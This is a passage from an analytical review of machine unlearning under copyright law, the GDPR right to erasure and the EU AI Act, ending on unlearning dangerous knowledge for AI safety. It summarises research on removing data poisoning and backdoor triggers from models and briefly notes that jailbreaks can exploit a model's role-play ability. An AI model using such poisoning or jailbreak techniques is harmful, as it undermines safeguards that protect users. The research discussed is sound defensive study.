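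Scharrenberg and Sun first trained both models on the whole collection. They then treated about 130 pairs as the forget set, to simulate rights holders demanding the removal of certain books or of everything by certain authors. They applied negative preference optimisation, using the other 350 or so pairs as the retain set.

Scharrenberg and Sun built an evaluation tool called PSALM to score the results. It gives GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, detailed instructions based on EU case law and literary theory. GPT-5-nano compares each output with the original passage and assigns one of five grades, from 0 for "clearly different" to 1 for "identical or near-identical". It grades style (including narrative voice) and content (characters, plot, the sequence of scenes and the fictional world). It also grades possible defences, including parody and quotation. For literal overlap, they used two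 standard measures of shared wording and an exact-match test, which an output passes only if it contains the entire passage.

After unlearning, exact matches on the forget set fell to zero in both English and Dutch. The average scores are below, and the ranges in the last column cover both languages together.

| Forget set | Original model | After training on the books | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
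| Literal overlap, English | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Literal overlap, Dutch | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Style, English | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Style, Dutch | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Content, English | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Content, Dutch | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |

Unlearning clearly had a large effect. In English, it brought style and content scores back to within about 0.13 of the original model, which had never trained on this collection. The evidence for a lasting residue comes more from the Dutch results, where the gap was at least 0.15. The averages also don't show the outputs that would matter most in a lawsuit. Some responses to forget-set requests were still "very similar" or "near-identical" to the source on individual dimensions, especially characters and fictional worlds. A rights holder needs only one such output to bring a complaint, but Scharrenberg and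 Sun do not report how many there were.

Whether the books caused the residue is less certain. According to the paper's description of its method, the original models received prompts about abstract scenarios and themes, while the trained and unlearned models received the requests from the training data. Those requests mention characters, settings and events from the books, so a model could score higher just by following them. (Elsewhere the paper refers to comparisons on shared prompts, without resolving the inconsistency.) Scharrenberg and Sun's statistical test also cannot support their claim that the unlearned models had not returned to their original state, because the results table compares those models, on the retain set, with the models trained on the books.

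The scores have no established legal meaning. Scharrenberg and Sun checked GPT-5-nano on 50 pairs of texts that they had written to represent known degrees of similarity, and about 95% of its grades were within 0.1 of the intended one. This shows that it follows their instructions consistently, but they acknowledge that no copyright lawyer checked whether those instructions lead to the conclusions a court would reach. Characters, where some of the residue remained, were also among the dimensions GPT-5-nano graded least accurately. And two writers can share some of what PSALM counts as style, such as vocabulary and sentence length, without either having copied the other.

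The side effects are easier to interpret. Exact matches on the retain set, which unlearning was supposed to leave unchanged, fell from 1.00 to 0.55 in English and from 0.95 to 0.45 in Dutch. A publisher with a licence to reproduce those books would have lost about half of the exact reproduction it paid for. Unlearning also made the outputs for the forget set look less like quotations. EU law permits quotation under certain conditions, so unlearning can remove a possible defence while the outputs still partly resemble the protected text.

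The setting was also extreme, because the models had almost memorized the passages, and a developer would rarely train a commercial model to that point. The study illustrates that a test for exact copies can give a perfect result while other kinds of similarity remain measurable. It does not establish how much similarity would remain in a large model, or whether a court would care.

### What courts and developers should expect

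Bogen and colleagues want developers to test each unlearning method against one specific body of law, not to give up on unlearning. The same result can succeed under one body of law and fail under another. Zero exact matches might satisfy a newspaper that objects to word-for-word copies of its articles, but a novelist who objects to the reuse of her characters would need a different test. Whether the result satisfies a right to erasure is a separate question with its own rules.

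They also want courts and regulators to consider the whole system, including the controls around the model. A filter may protect a rights holder better than any change to the model's parameters, and acceptable-use policies and licence terms can address what users do with the outputs. They propose that courts and regulators apply a standard of reasonable best efforts. For example, a court might expect a company to remove specific works from its model and suppress related outputs. If the company had done so, the court would not impose a massive fine just because the system still produced something similar.

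Their last recommendation is to give up on building a model that can do "everything but X". They draw on the computer scientist Ed Felten, who called the equivalent hope for computers the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A single-purpose machine such as a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but it also has few uses. Nobody has found a way to build a computer that runs every program except the ones that infringe copyright. For the same reason, a model flexible enough to draw anything a user describes can draw Mickey Mouse.

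The weak point in this advice is the word "reasonable". If it means whatever current methods can do, a company could run a cheap procedure, report zero exact matches and claim to have done its best. When discussing privacy, the authors suggest judging suppression by how hard it is for testers to extract the material. Courts could use the same test for copyright, but they would still have to decide how hard extraction must be. Several of the authors have moved to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google since writing the paper, and these companies would benefit from a lenient threshold. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason for courts to set the threshold themselves.

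The authors also predict that technical solutions for unlearning are unlikely to improve significantly any time soon. They give no measure or date by which to judge this, and they made the prediction while research on the subject was growing quickly. Their search in December 2024 found 810 preprints on unlearning, more than half of them from that year.

Almost two years later, the prediction looks about right for removal. In 2026 Yoon and colleagues still found that the usual techniques for language models do not generally guarantee a result like the retrained reference model. The prediction looks weaker for side effects, because in 2025 Peng and colleagues largely repaired one of them, the loss of a small model's ability to use information from the prompt. Scharrenberg and Sun's results are little evidence either way, because they used a method from 2024.

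Progress could also come from better ways to measure similarity. Bogen and colleagues argue that no program can comprehensively determine which works are substantially similar, and PSALM is an early attempt to approximate that judgement. If lawyers found that the results of a tool like it usually matched their own judgements, developers could use it to train models or filter outputs. It would still not account for what a user meant to do with the result, or how the result would affect sales. Better removal methods would also not solve the problem seen with CommonCanvas, because its developers had never put Disney's images into the model.

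Courts rarely demand perfection. Notice and takedown, for example, requires an online host to remove a file, not to guarantee that no copy will ever reappear. The paper recommends best efforts for this reason. But a company's efforts to prevent an infringing output generally don't affect whether the output infringes. They matter more when a court decides on the remedy.

Scharrenberg and Sun describe three positions a court could take on the similarity left after unlearning. It could hold the company liable for any protected expression that remains, and consider the company's efforts only when choosing a proportionate remedy. It could ask whether the remaining similarity is substantial enough to matter. Or it could accept a diligent process and tolerate some residual risk. Only the last position would make the objection fully correct, and they do not claim that courts have adopted it.

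The objection is strongest on remedies. US copyright law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing articles, and some scholars have discussed whether that could include a model. A judge considering such an order has to compare unlearning with the loss of the entire model, including everything it learned from other people's work. Imperfect unlearning could be the better choice, provided the judge knows which outputs it still allows.

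## Whether unlearning can satisfy a right to erasure

A right to erasure concerns whether a company may keep using a person's data at all, so it applies even if the model never reveals that data. Copyright disputes over a model usually begin with something the model produced. Removing the data therefore matters more for erasure than for copyright, and a filter that only hides the data may not be enough.

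In *Forget Me Not?* (*Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, 2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad conclude that unlearning is a useful partial remedy but cannot fulfil a company's privacy duties by itself. A company can run an unlearning procedure on a person's data and formally comply, even if that data still affects the model. They want regulators to combine unlearning with limits on data collection, differential privacy and outside oversight, and to match the remedy to the seriousness of the violation.

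They take much of their technical case from Bogen and colleagues, three of whom they thank for guidance. They keep the distinction between removal and suppression and add a middle category for approximate methods. They argue that if a regulator reads the right to erasure literally, only a method with a guarantee gives a defensible assurance.

The article is less reliable on technical detail. It credits Shumailov and colleagues with showing that an attacker who has a model's parameters can extract data hidden behind a filter, but their paper, "UnUnlearning", reports no experiments and excludes privacy from its scope. The legal point still holds, because a filter by definition leaves the parameters unchanged.

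A more serious confusion concerns the retrained reference model. Hutson and colleagues write that traces of a person's data may persist even in a model that matches this reference. But the reference was trained without her records, so anything a matching model reveals about her must come from somewhere else, such as copies the company missed or things other people wrote. The source matters legally because the company should delete the copies it missed but may have every right to keep what other people wrote.

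Most of the legal analysis concerns the GDPR. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also lets consumers have businesses delete their personal information, but Hutson and colleagues treat it mainly as a parallel to the GDPR. They note that US privacy law has relied more on notice and choice than on broad limits on how companies use data.

They also consider other GDPR duties, which unlearning fits less well than it fits erasure. Suppose an email provider trains a general-purpose model on customers' messages that it collected only to run the email service. The provider could make the model unlearn the messages later, but by then it would already have benefited from a use that the GDPR's limits on purpose are meant to prevent. The duty to correct false data also fits poorly, because removing a wrong birth date from a model does not supply the right one.

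### Whether Article 17 covers a trained model

Article 17 concerns personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. This clearly includes a stored medical record, but it is unsettled whether it includes a model trained on that record.

In *Algorithms that forget* (2023), Juliussen, Rui and Johansen observe that Article 17 gives little guidance on how a company should erase data, and describe trained models as "downstream derivatives" of the personal data used to train them. But the fact that a model is derived from personal data doesn't settle whether it contains any. A country's average wage is calculated from millions of people's salaries but contains nobody's personal data. A model that recites a woman's home address whenever someone types her name is much more like a copy of her data.

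The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warned in Opinion 28/2024 that personal data "may still remain 'absorbed' in the parameters of the model", even if the developer never intended the model to produce it (quoted in Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, *Models in the dark*, 2026). The EDPB treats a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it or obtaining such data through queries is insignificant.

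The answer can therefore differ between models. It may also differ between people, since a model is more likely to have memorised information about someone who appears on thousands of web pages than about someone who appears once. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a model does not retain everything in its training data, so a company has to examine the model itself to learn what it contains.

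Under the EDPB's test, if suppression made it practically impossible to recover a person's data, the model might no longer contain personal data about her in the legal sense, even though the data had not been removed. A filter on a website would not prevent someone who had the model's parameters from recovering the data.

California's legislature addressed the question more directly in a 2024 amendment to the CCPA, which lists AI systems capable of outputting personal information among the forms that such information can take.

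### Following one request

Suppose Ingrid posted for years on a public forum for people with Crohn's disease, under her own name and with photographs. A company collected the forum's contents and used them to train a model that handles text and images. Ingrid now asks the company to delete her data, and she has valid grounds under Article 17.

To erase Ingrid's data, the company first has to find it. Deletion laws are often written on the assumption that a business can look up a customer's account, but Ingrid has no account with this company, and the training data is not organised by person. A search for her name will miss posts that mention her only by nickname and return posts about other people called Ingrid.

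Photographs are harder to find. Suppose the dataset contains a billion of them, 200 of which show Ingrid. A face-matching tool that finds 90% of her photographs and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others would miss 20 of hers and flag about 10,000 that don't show her, so someone would have to check more than 10,000 pictures to answer one request.

Finding Ingrid's data in the model itself may be impossible. The most developed technique is to plant invented facts, called canaries, in the training data and later test whether the model reveals them. Only the developer can do this, and the results show how much the model leaks in general, not what it has learned about Ingrid.

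According to Grasshoff and colleagues, the French data protection authority, CNIL, has suggested that a company generally cannot identify a particular person within its model. A company that demonstrates this could refuse the request under Article 12 of the GDPR, which Grasshoff and colleagues call a potentially dangerous loophole. The excuse is also weak if the company still has the training data, because to retrain without Ingrid's posts it has to find them in the dataset, not in the parameters.

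Suppression requires less searching, because the company can block answers about Ingrid without finding every post. But to honor her erasure request this way, the company has to keep her name and enough detail to distinguish her from others for as long as the filter runs.

Some of the 180 photographs show Ingrid at her sister's wedding, and in others she is walking past in the background. Bogen and colleagues find no obvious rule for deciding which photographs to remove. The model can still learn her face from the wedding photographs if the company deletes only the pictures of Ingrid alone, but deleting them all also removes pictures of her relatives, who may be happy to stay in the data. Blurring Ingrid in shared photographs before retraining might satisfy everyone, although it would depend on the same imperfect face matching.

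A filter avoids the choice, because it could block recognisable pictures of Ingrid whichever photographs remained in the dataset. But like the Spiderman filter, it would have to recognise what it blocks, so the company would keep processing Ingrid's facial features.

Once the company has settled the list, it can retrain the model. Hutson and colleagues cite an experiment by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich on a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its original training took 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor). Repeating that training on 1,000 processors would take nearly eight days, which a company could do occasionally but not for every request. Eldan and Russinovich took about one GPU-hour to make the model stop producing Harry Potter material, but their method does not guarantee that the material was removed from the model.

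Unlearning can also create a privacy risk for the person who requests it. Min Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that an attacker who can query a model before and after unlearning can sometimes work out whose data the developer removed, by comparing how the two versions respond to that person's records. In some cases, this comparison reveals that a person was in the training data more reliably than an attack on the original model alone. Even the fact that Ingrid posted on a Crohn's forum is sensitive, and her erasure request could reveal it.

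Hutson and colleagues recommend SISA, the sharding method, partly because an auditor could compare the models from before and after a deletion. Their proposal assumes that retraining a shard always produces the same parameters, although training is random. Elsewhere in the article, they warn that an attacker could make the same comparison. An auditor who received both versions in confidence would pose little risk, but the danger is greater when a company has published the old model.

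Even after successful removal, the model may still guess from other patients' posts that Ingrid has Crohn's disease if a user types in her age, her symptoms and the drug she takes. Bogen and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable if Ingrid's complaint was that she never consented to the use of her data. The company has stopped using her data, and may have a lawful basis for using the other patients' data and whatever the user typed. If the system saves the guess in a profile of Ingrid, the company has created a new record, which it can find and delete in the ordinary way. California's privacy regulators regard such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone.

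If Ingrid is worried about the guess itself, suppression suits her better than removal. The provider could train the model not to speculate about the health of named people, although a user might get around this by leaving out her name. Removal could prevent the guess only if the provider took out so many other patients' records that the model no longer recognised the disease.

### Deadlines

Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay". Article 12 gives a company one month to tell the person what action it has taken. The company can extend this deadline by two months when requests are complex or numerous. The CCPA allows 45 days for a response, extendable to 90.

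Hutson and colleagues report proposals to collect requests and retrain every few months or once a year. Suppose the company retrains every three months and each run takes two weeks. If Ingrid's request arrives the day after a run begins, she will wait almost three months for the next run to start and another two weeks for it to finish. That is longer than even the extended GDPR deadline. With annual retraining, she could wait more than a year.

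The company could tell Ingrid within a month that it had deleted her posts from the dataset and scheduled an update to the model. It would then have to persuade a regulator that the remaining delay was not "undue". Hutson and colleagues think regulators might tolerate a short delay, and suggest that policymakers may need to say explicitly whether companies can batch requests. Meanwhile, the company could install a filter within minutes, which would be a valuable stopgap even if suppression does not count as erasure.

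### Search results, retraining and deleting the whole model

Search engines provide the best-known precedent for suppression. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how widely Google had to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name. According to Bogen and colleagues, Google had to remove them from every EU member state's version of its search engine, but not worldwide. It also had to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through such a search, or at least "seriously discourage" them. The ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage.

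The ruling gives only limited support to a model provider, which could argue that a good but imperfect filter should satisfy Ingrid too. The court was deciding how far the duty reached geographically, not whether hiding data is the same as erasing it. A search engine also points to pages that other people publish, and a newspaper may have good reasons to keep an old article online. The company that trained a model on Ingrid's posts made the model itself, so there is no separate publisher whose interests would justify keeping her data. The ruling is most helpful to someone who mainly wants to stop strangers from finding information about her.

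Full retraining without a person's data guarantees erasure, which a filter does not, and keeps what the company learned from everyone else. Juliussen and colleagues argue that a person can demand full retraining under Article 17 because no other method had a proven guarantee. If the developer did not build a large language model in shards, the alternative to full retraining is to accept some uncertainty about whether the data has been erased.

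US regulators have sometimes gone further and ordered companies to destroy their models. Everalbum, a photo app, built facial-recognition models from pictures it had unlawfully kept. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered it to delete any models or algorithms developed with those pictures and to document the deletion. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It ensures that the data no longer affects the company's products, and it stops the company from profiting from its violation.

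The order was a response to Everalbum's misconduct, not to one person's request, so it is of little help in determining what Ingrid could demand. Her posts might be a millionth of the training data, and destroying the model would also deprive other users of it. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor whom Hutson and colleagues cite, wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much the tainted data contributed to the model, and whether a milder remedy would work. All three factors make the case for deletion much stronger against a company that built a face-recognition product from unlawful photographs than against one that included a few forum posts in a huge dataset.

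Hutson and colleagues see unlearning as a way to make such orders less drastic. They propose settlements that require a company to remove the affected data if feasible and otherwise delete the model. The order should name the permitted methods, require tests before and after, and set a time limit. It could also impose filters, but should state that these fulfil duties about outputs, not the duty to delete.

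### Copies and derived models

So far, Ingrid's request has involved one company and one model. In practice, one company may collect the data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth offer the result to the public. Grasshoff and colleagues reviewed the technical literature and regulators' guidance on erasure in such supply chains. They call derived models that nobody can adequately trace "models in the dark". Companies in the chain typically know only their immediate suppliers and customers, and someone using a chatbot may not know which earlier models it came from.

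Ingrid may therefore send her request to the wrong place. If the company behind the chatbot removes her data from its own version, the original model will still contain it. If the original developer removes the data, every company that has already adapted the model will still have the old version.

The developer's next steps depend on how it distributed the model. If it kept the parameters on its own servers and only sold access, it has one model to update. If it gave copies to selected companies, Article 19 requires it to inform them of the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. CNIL also expects the developer to send them the updated model and, if necessary, bind them by contract to use only that version.

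Sending the update may itself be a burden. Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a developer that sent a new copy to 1,000 companies would have to transfer about 810 terabytes. A company that had adapted the old version would also have to repeat its own training on the new one. This burden is considerable, but a developer with ten business customers could manage it.

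Public release is much harder to undo. Article 17 requires a company that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it, taking into account the available technology and the cost. Meta reported in 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. Meta cannot contact everyone who downloaded them, and those it reached could ignore the message. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as software companies do with their products, but acknowledge that enforcement would be limited.

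An update could even make matters worse for Ingrid. Anyone who kept the old parameters could compare them with the new ones and use the attack that Chen and colleagues described. Distributing the corrected model more widely lets more people make this comparison.

Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that effectively enforcing the right to erasure is currently infeasible. Their review supports this for models that anyone can download, but the conclusion is too sweeping for a model kept on one company's servers, where the remaining obstacles are mainly cost and proof. They did not test any erasure methods themselves. Hutson and colleagues want deletion orders to cover derived models and require companies to keep an inventory of them. That is reasonable for versions a company made or licensed, but a company cannot list copies it does not know about.

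### How much effort the law requires

The main reply to these objections is that the law may not demand perfect erasure. CNIL says a company may in principle refuse a request if fulfilling it would require retraining a model at very high cost. Researchers at Stockholm University's *REFLECT-ML* project argue that the law often does not require complete removal of a person's data from a model. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* also treats the adequacy of deletion as case-specific, but doubts that approximate unlearning would meet the standard of complete and permanent erasure in some privacy laws.

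The text of the GDPR supports this reply only in part. It refers to cost and disproportionate effort in the rules on informing other companies about an erasure. The duty to erase in Article 17(1) has no such limit, and the listed exceptions cover purposes such as freedom of expression and legal claims, not expense. A company that pleads cost therefore has to rely on more general principles, such as its freedom to conduct a business. At least one regulator, CNIL, finds this persuasive, but Juliussen and colleagues' reading is closer to the wording of Article 17.

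Hutson and colleagues say that regulators have not yet given definitive guidance on how completely a model must forget a person's information, but they can imagine a standard of reasonable effort. A company would use the best available methods, and the model would no longer predictably output the information. A remote chance of a leak would be tolerable. However, they expect that regulators would find a violation if the model still gave out a person's exact home address as it appeared in the training data.

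A company partly controls how much it costs to remove data from its model, because it can choose whether to record where the data came from and whether to train in shards. If regulators accept without further questions that removal is too expensive, the companies that prepared least will have the best excuse. Hutson and colleagues want investigators to ask whether a company can remove a consumer's data from its model and, if not, why not. Under their proposed settlement terms, a company that cannot remove the data would lose the model. That penalty makes sense after a serious violation but would be excessive for an ordinary request to a company that had otherwise obeyed the law.

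For Ingrid, a reasonable effort might mean that the company deletes her posts from the dataset immediately, blocks answers about her in the current model, and leaves her data out of the next one. Developers replace their models often, so excluding her from a training run that would happen anyway takes little work beyond finding her data. She would have to wait, but eventually the company would retire the last model trained on her posts. This works only if the company trains the new model from scratch. Her data may still influence a model that starts from the old parameters or trains on text that the old model wrote.

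## Whether unlearning can help meet the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, mostly regulates how AI systems behave, whereas a right to erasure governs whose data a company may use. The provider of a medical system, for example, must make it accurate enough whether or not any patient complains. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) argue that such duties could give unlearning a new purpose. Their paper is the most hopeful of those on unlearning's limits. They cite the critiques by Bogen, Barez, Shumailov and their colleagues, but treat the shortfalls as research tasks rather than reasons to give up.

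They define unlearning as any technique that changes a model's parameters. This includes many suppression methods without guarantees, but excludes filters and system prompts.

### The duties and their dates

The Act's relevant rules apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU, the provider must also mitigate that risk and protect the model against attacks.

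The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives researchers more time to work on accuracy, which the Act requires only of high-risk systems. It doesn't give them more time to work on copyright or the dangerous outputs of general-purpose models, where unlearning has some of its most serious problems.

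A code of practice details the duties for general-purpose models. Marino and colleagues worked from its first draft, which proposed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Their claim that providers of these models must reduce bias therefore depends partly on a draft. They also wanted lawmakers to explicitly endorse unlearning as a way to comply. This would reassure providers, but they could use unlearning without an endorsement because most of the duties concern results.

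### Six possible uses

Marino and colleagues went through the Act and found six uses for unlearning.

| Use | Duty | What unlearning would have to do | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate (Article 15) and any remaining risk to health and safety acceptable (Article 9) | Remove the effect of mislabelled, outdated or unrepresentative examples | Finding those examples; controlling side effects |
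| Bias | Providers must reduce discrimination by high-risk systems (Article 9) and by models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Remove the data or features that cause the bias | Finding the cause; unlearning cannot add missing data |
| Confidentiality attacks | High-risk systems and models with systemic risk must resist attacks (Articles 15 and 55) | Remove confidential data that an attacker could extract | Removal can expose other people's data; methods often fail against new attacks |
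| Data poisoning | The same security duties | Remove the effect of examples that an attacker planted | Planted examples can look like clean ones; most current methods fail |
| Harmful outputs | Providers must reduce risks from high-risk systems (Article 9) and systemic risks (Article 55) | Remove the data or concepts behind bad medical advice, stereotypes or help with weapons | A concept has no definite forget set; useful knowledge may disappear too |
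| Copyright | Providers of general-purpose models need a copyright policy that respects opt-outs (Article 53) | Make the model less likely to reproduce protected works | Similar outputs can arise from other data; hard to measure |

Accuracy looks the most promising of the six. A provider may not need to find every bad example, because the Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy. But while some studies found that removing only part of the bad data improved accuracy, others suggest that doing so can reduce it.

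Marino and colleagues think training with differential privacy, which caps each record's influence from the start, is a better defense against confidentiality attacks than unlearning. Unlearning happens after training, and removing the records that a model reveals most easily can leave other records more exposed than before, which researchers call the onion effect. Suppose a hospital's model leaks details of its three most unusual patients. After the hospital removes their records from the model, the next most unusual patients may become easier to identify. Unlearning is still relevant for a company that cannot train the model itself, or that discovers the leak too late for retraining to be practical.

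Unlearning comes too late to meet part of the copyright duty. EU law lets rights holders opt their works out of data mining, and Marino and colleagues assume that a company breaks the rule when it trains on an opted-out work. Removing the work later could reduce the risk of infringing outputs but would not undo that violation. Companies would also have to verify opt-outs, because someone could damage a model by demanding the removal of works they do not own.

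Marino and colleagues deliberately leave out Article 10, which sets quality rules for the data used to train high-risk systems. They read these rules as applying to the dataset itself, so no change to the model can make up for bad data. They leave open whether a provider that has repaired its dataset must also remove the effect of the old data from models already trained on it. If so, unlearning might take less compute than retraining.

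### An example with corrupted hiring records

Suppose a company trains a system to shortlist job applicants, using 100,000 past hiring decisions. Before training, an insider changed 1,000 of these records so that qualified women appeared as rejected. As a result, the system underrates women. The company must address poor accuracy and data poisoning under Article 15, and discrimination under Article 9.

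Someone first has to identify the forget set. This is harder than with an erasure request, where the person asking can say who she is, because nobody lists the altered records and they look just like genuine rejections. The company could start with a qualified woman whom the system wrongly rejected and use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. But this may not work. Wenjie Li, Jiawei Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even the most advanced influence functions could not reliably trace a poisoned model's behaviour to particular parts of the training data.

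Suppose the company instead checks its paper files and finds 800 of the 1,000 altered records. Exact unlearning would then produce a model equivalent to one retrained on the other 99,200 records, of which 200 are still false. In experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated, Goel and colleagues (2024) found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that even a model retrained without 80% of the manipulated examples kept the harmful behaviour. If the same happened with the hiring data, the company could meet the strict definition of unlearning and still have a system that discriminates.

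The retrained reference is therefore a poor standard when the forget set is incomplete. Goel and colleagues also found that selective synaptic dampening, an approximate method, could remove the effect of one kind of poisoning when they had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. It did better than retraining because the goal was to fix the behaviour, not to imitate a model that had learned from the remaining bad examples. But this was a backdoor attack, which teaches the model to misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. Falsified hiring decisions have no such trigger, so the result may not apply to them. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that several practical methods failed against various kinds of poisoning.

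The company probably does not need a mathematical guarantee that the altered records have no influence. Marino and colleagues think the main test for the accuracy duty should be accuracy itself, and the test for discrimination should be the usual measures of bias. Ken Liu, in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, also thinks that correcting a model may not need a formal guarantee, partly because the law does not mandate corrections as it does the withdrawal of personal data. The AI Act weakens that reason, since it can make a correction compulsory. The better reason is that the duties concern the system's accuracy, fairness and security, and a guarantee about 800 records would establish none of these.

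To show that the correction worked, the company could collect new applications, have people verify which applicants are qualified, and compare the percentages of qualified men and women the system shortlists. A precise comparison requires many applications. Suppose the test includes 400 qualified applicants of each sex, and the system shortlists 60% of the men and 58% of the women. The margin of error on that two-point gap is about seven points, so the true gap could be as large as nine points. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 4,600 qualified applicants of each sex.

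The company would also have to decide how small a gap is small enough, because Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no number. Technical standards could help. However, *Standardised bias?*, an article on their role under the Act, describes the existing European document on bias in classification systems as a technical specification, not a standard, and reports that another document, on managing bias, was still in preparation. Equality bodies, public agencies that work against discrimination, might also examine the company's evidence. Mittelstadt (2025) wrote *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* as a guide for them.

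Checking this kind of correction is easier than checking that a company has erased someone's data. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) notes that users cannot tell whether a company has unlearned their data, and that the company has little incentive to do so because unlearning can make its model less accurate and less profitable. An outsider with access to the hiring system could measure its shortlisting rates without seeing the parameters, and the company also gains from a system that recognises good applicants. The removal of a hidden backdoor is harder to check. The company can test whether the system still responds to a trigger it knows about, but good results on ordinary applicants would not rule out an undiscovered trigger.

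Unlearning would help less if the bias came from missing data. Suppose nobody altered the records, but only 5,000 of the 100,000 applicants were women, and the system judges women badly because it has seen so few. There are no false records to remove. The company could balance the groups by removing 90,000 of the men's records, but it would lose most of its data and gain no new information about women. Collecting more women's applications would address the cause directly.

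### The revised version

Marino and colleagues released the first version of the paper in February 2025 and a revision in November. NeurIPS accepted it for oral presentation. In December, the conference put Marino on a panel in *Oral 4C Position Paper Panels* with A. Feder Cooper, who worked on Bogen and colleagues' critique.

The revised abstract is more cautious than the first. It changes unlearning's "current potential" for helping providers comply with the Act to "current potential (or, in many cases, lack thereof)". It also attributes to "some" the view that AI regulation could offer important new uses for unlearning, which the first version stated directly. The claim that solving the open problems "will" unlock unlearning's potential was weakened to "could".

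Policymakers also have a smaller role in the revised abstract. The first abstract included a plan to identify legal ambiguities as well as technical gaps, and a call for policymakers to resolve them. The revised one mentions only technical gaps, and its call is to machine-learning researchers. This makes the argument more modest in one way, because it no longer depends on lawmakers' help. But some obstacles in the first version were legal questions that researchers can't settle, such as whether a provider must clean a model after repairing its dataset.

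### Which gaps better methods could close

Several gaps in the catalogue are research problems that could in principle be solved. Better methods might find mislabelled data more reliably, do less damage to the rest of the model or expose fewer of the remaining records. Marino and colleagues give no timetable and report no experiments of their own.

Even a perfect unlearning method would leave other gaps. It could not supply missing data or undo a copyright violation that took place during training. As with Spiderman, someone would still have to decide which examples belong in the forget set for "discrimination". A provider could remove openly sexist texts, but a model can also learn stereotypes from thousands of accurate news stories about male executives.

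The conceptual objection to unlearning matters less for complying with the AI Act than for meeting a right to erasure. Aslam (2025), in *Situating and Understanding Machine Unlearning, Ethically*, distinguishes between never knowing something, learning and then forgetting it, and acting as if one does not know it. Someone who never agreed to the use of her data may want the model to be as if it had never been trained on it. For several of the Act's duties, it may be enough for the model to act as if it did not know something. If a medical system stops giving dangerous advice and does not resume under realistic conditions, it matters less whether some trace of a bad training example remains. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, likewise argue that different senses of unlearning serve different needs, and want more concrete guidelines for judging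 whether it works.

Marino and colleagues propose judging unlearning by the behaviour that the provider wants to change. This saves them from having to define a perfect forget set, but it also weakens the case for unlearning. If only the behaviour matters, a provider can use filters, ordinary alignment training, differential privacy or whichever other technique changes it most reliably and efficiently. Unlearning is then one option among several, though Marino and colleagues cite work suggesting that it may need less computation than reinforcement learning, a common way to train models to behave as their developers want.

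Unlearning is most useful to a provider that cannot afford to retrain and knows which data caused the problem. The company in the hiring example could probably afford to retrain, because 100,000 records is a small dataset. A company that builds its product on a downloaded language model usually cannot, but it often has only the model's parameters and not the training data, so it would also struggle to identify what the model should unlearn.

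## Why removing dangerous knowledge is harder than removing data

A company that wants to remove falsified hiring records knows that particular records are to blame. Dangerous knowledge is harder to isolate, because much of what a weapon-builder needs is also in ordinary textbooks. This problem is central to the January 2025 critique by Barez and colleagues at Oxford, MIT, the UK's AI safety institute and elsewhere.

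The strict definition of unlearning requires a model to match one retrained without the removed data. Under a more demanding definition, the developer supplies examples of some unwanted knowledge or behaviour, and the unlearned model should no longer retain or show any of it. Suppose a developer lists 50 virology papers. A model retrained without them could still learn the same virology from 500 other papers, in which case it would meet the strict definition but fail the more demanding one. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) treats the two goals as separate problems, partly because researchers who confuse them choose the wrong baselines for their experiments.

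### Four uses in AI safety

Barez and colleagues consider four uses of unlearning and are most pessimistic about managing hazardous knowledge. They argue that even if a developer removes a topic, the model may rebuild the dangerous ability from its remaining knowledge.

They think unlearning can help against some jailbreaks by removing the effects of poisoned training data, and they cite experiments on this. But many ways around a model's safeguards exploit abilities that it needs for ordinary work. A model that can write a villain's dialogue for a novelist can also answer a harmful request in the villain's voice. Removing that ability would also stop the model from writing the novelist's dialogue.

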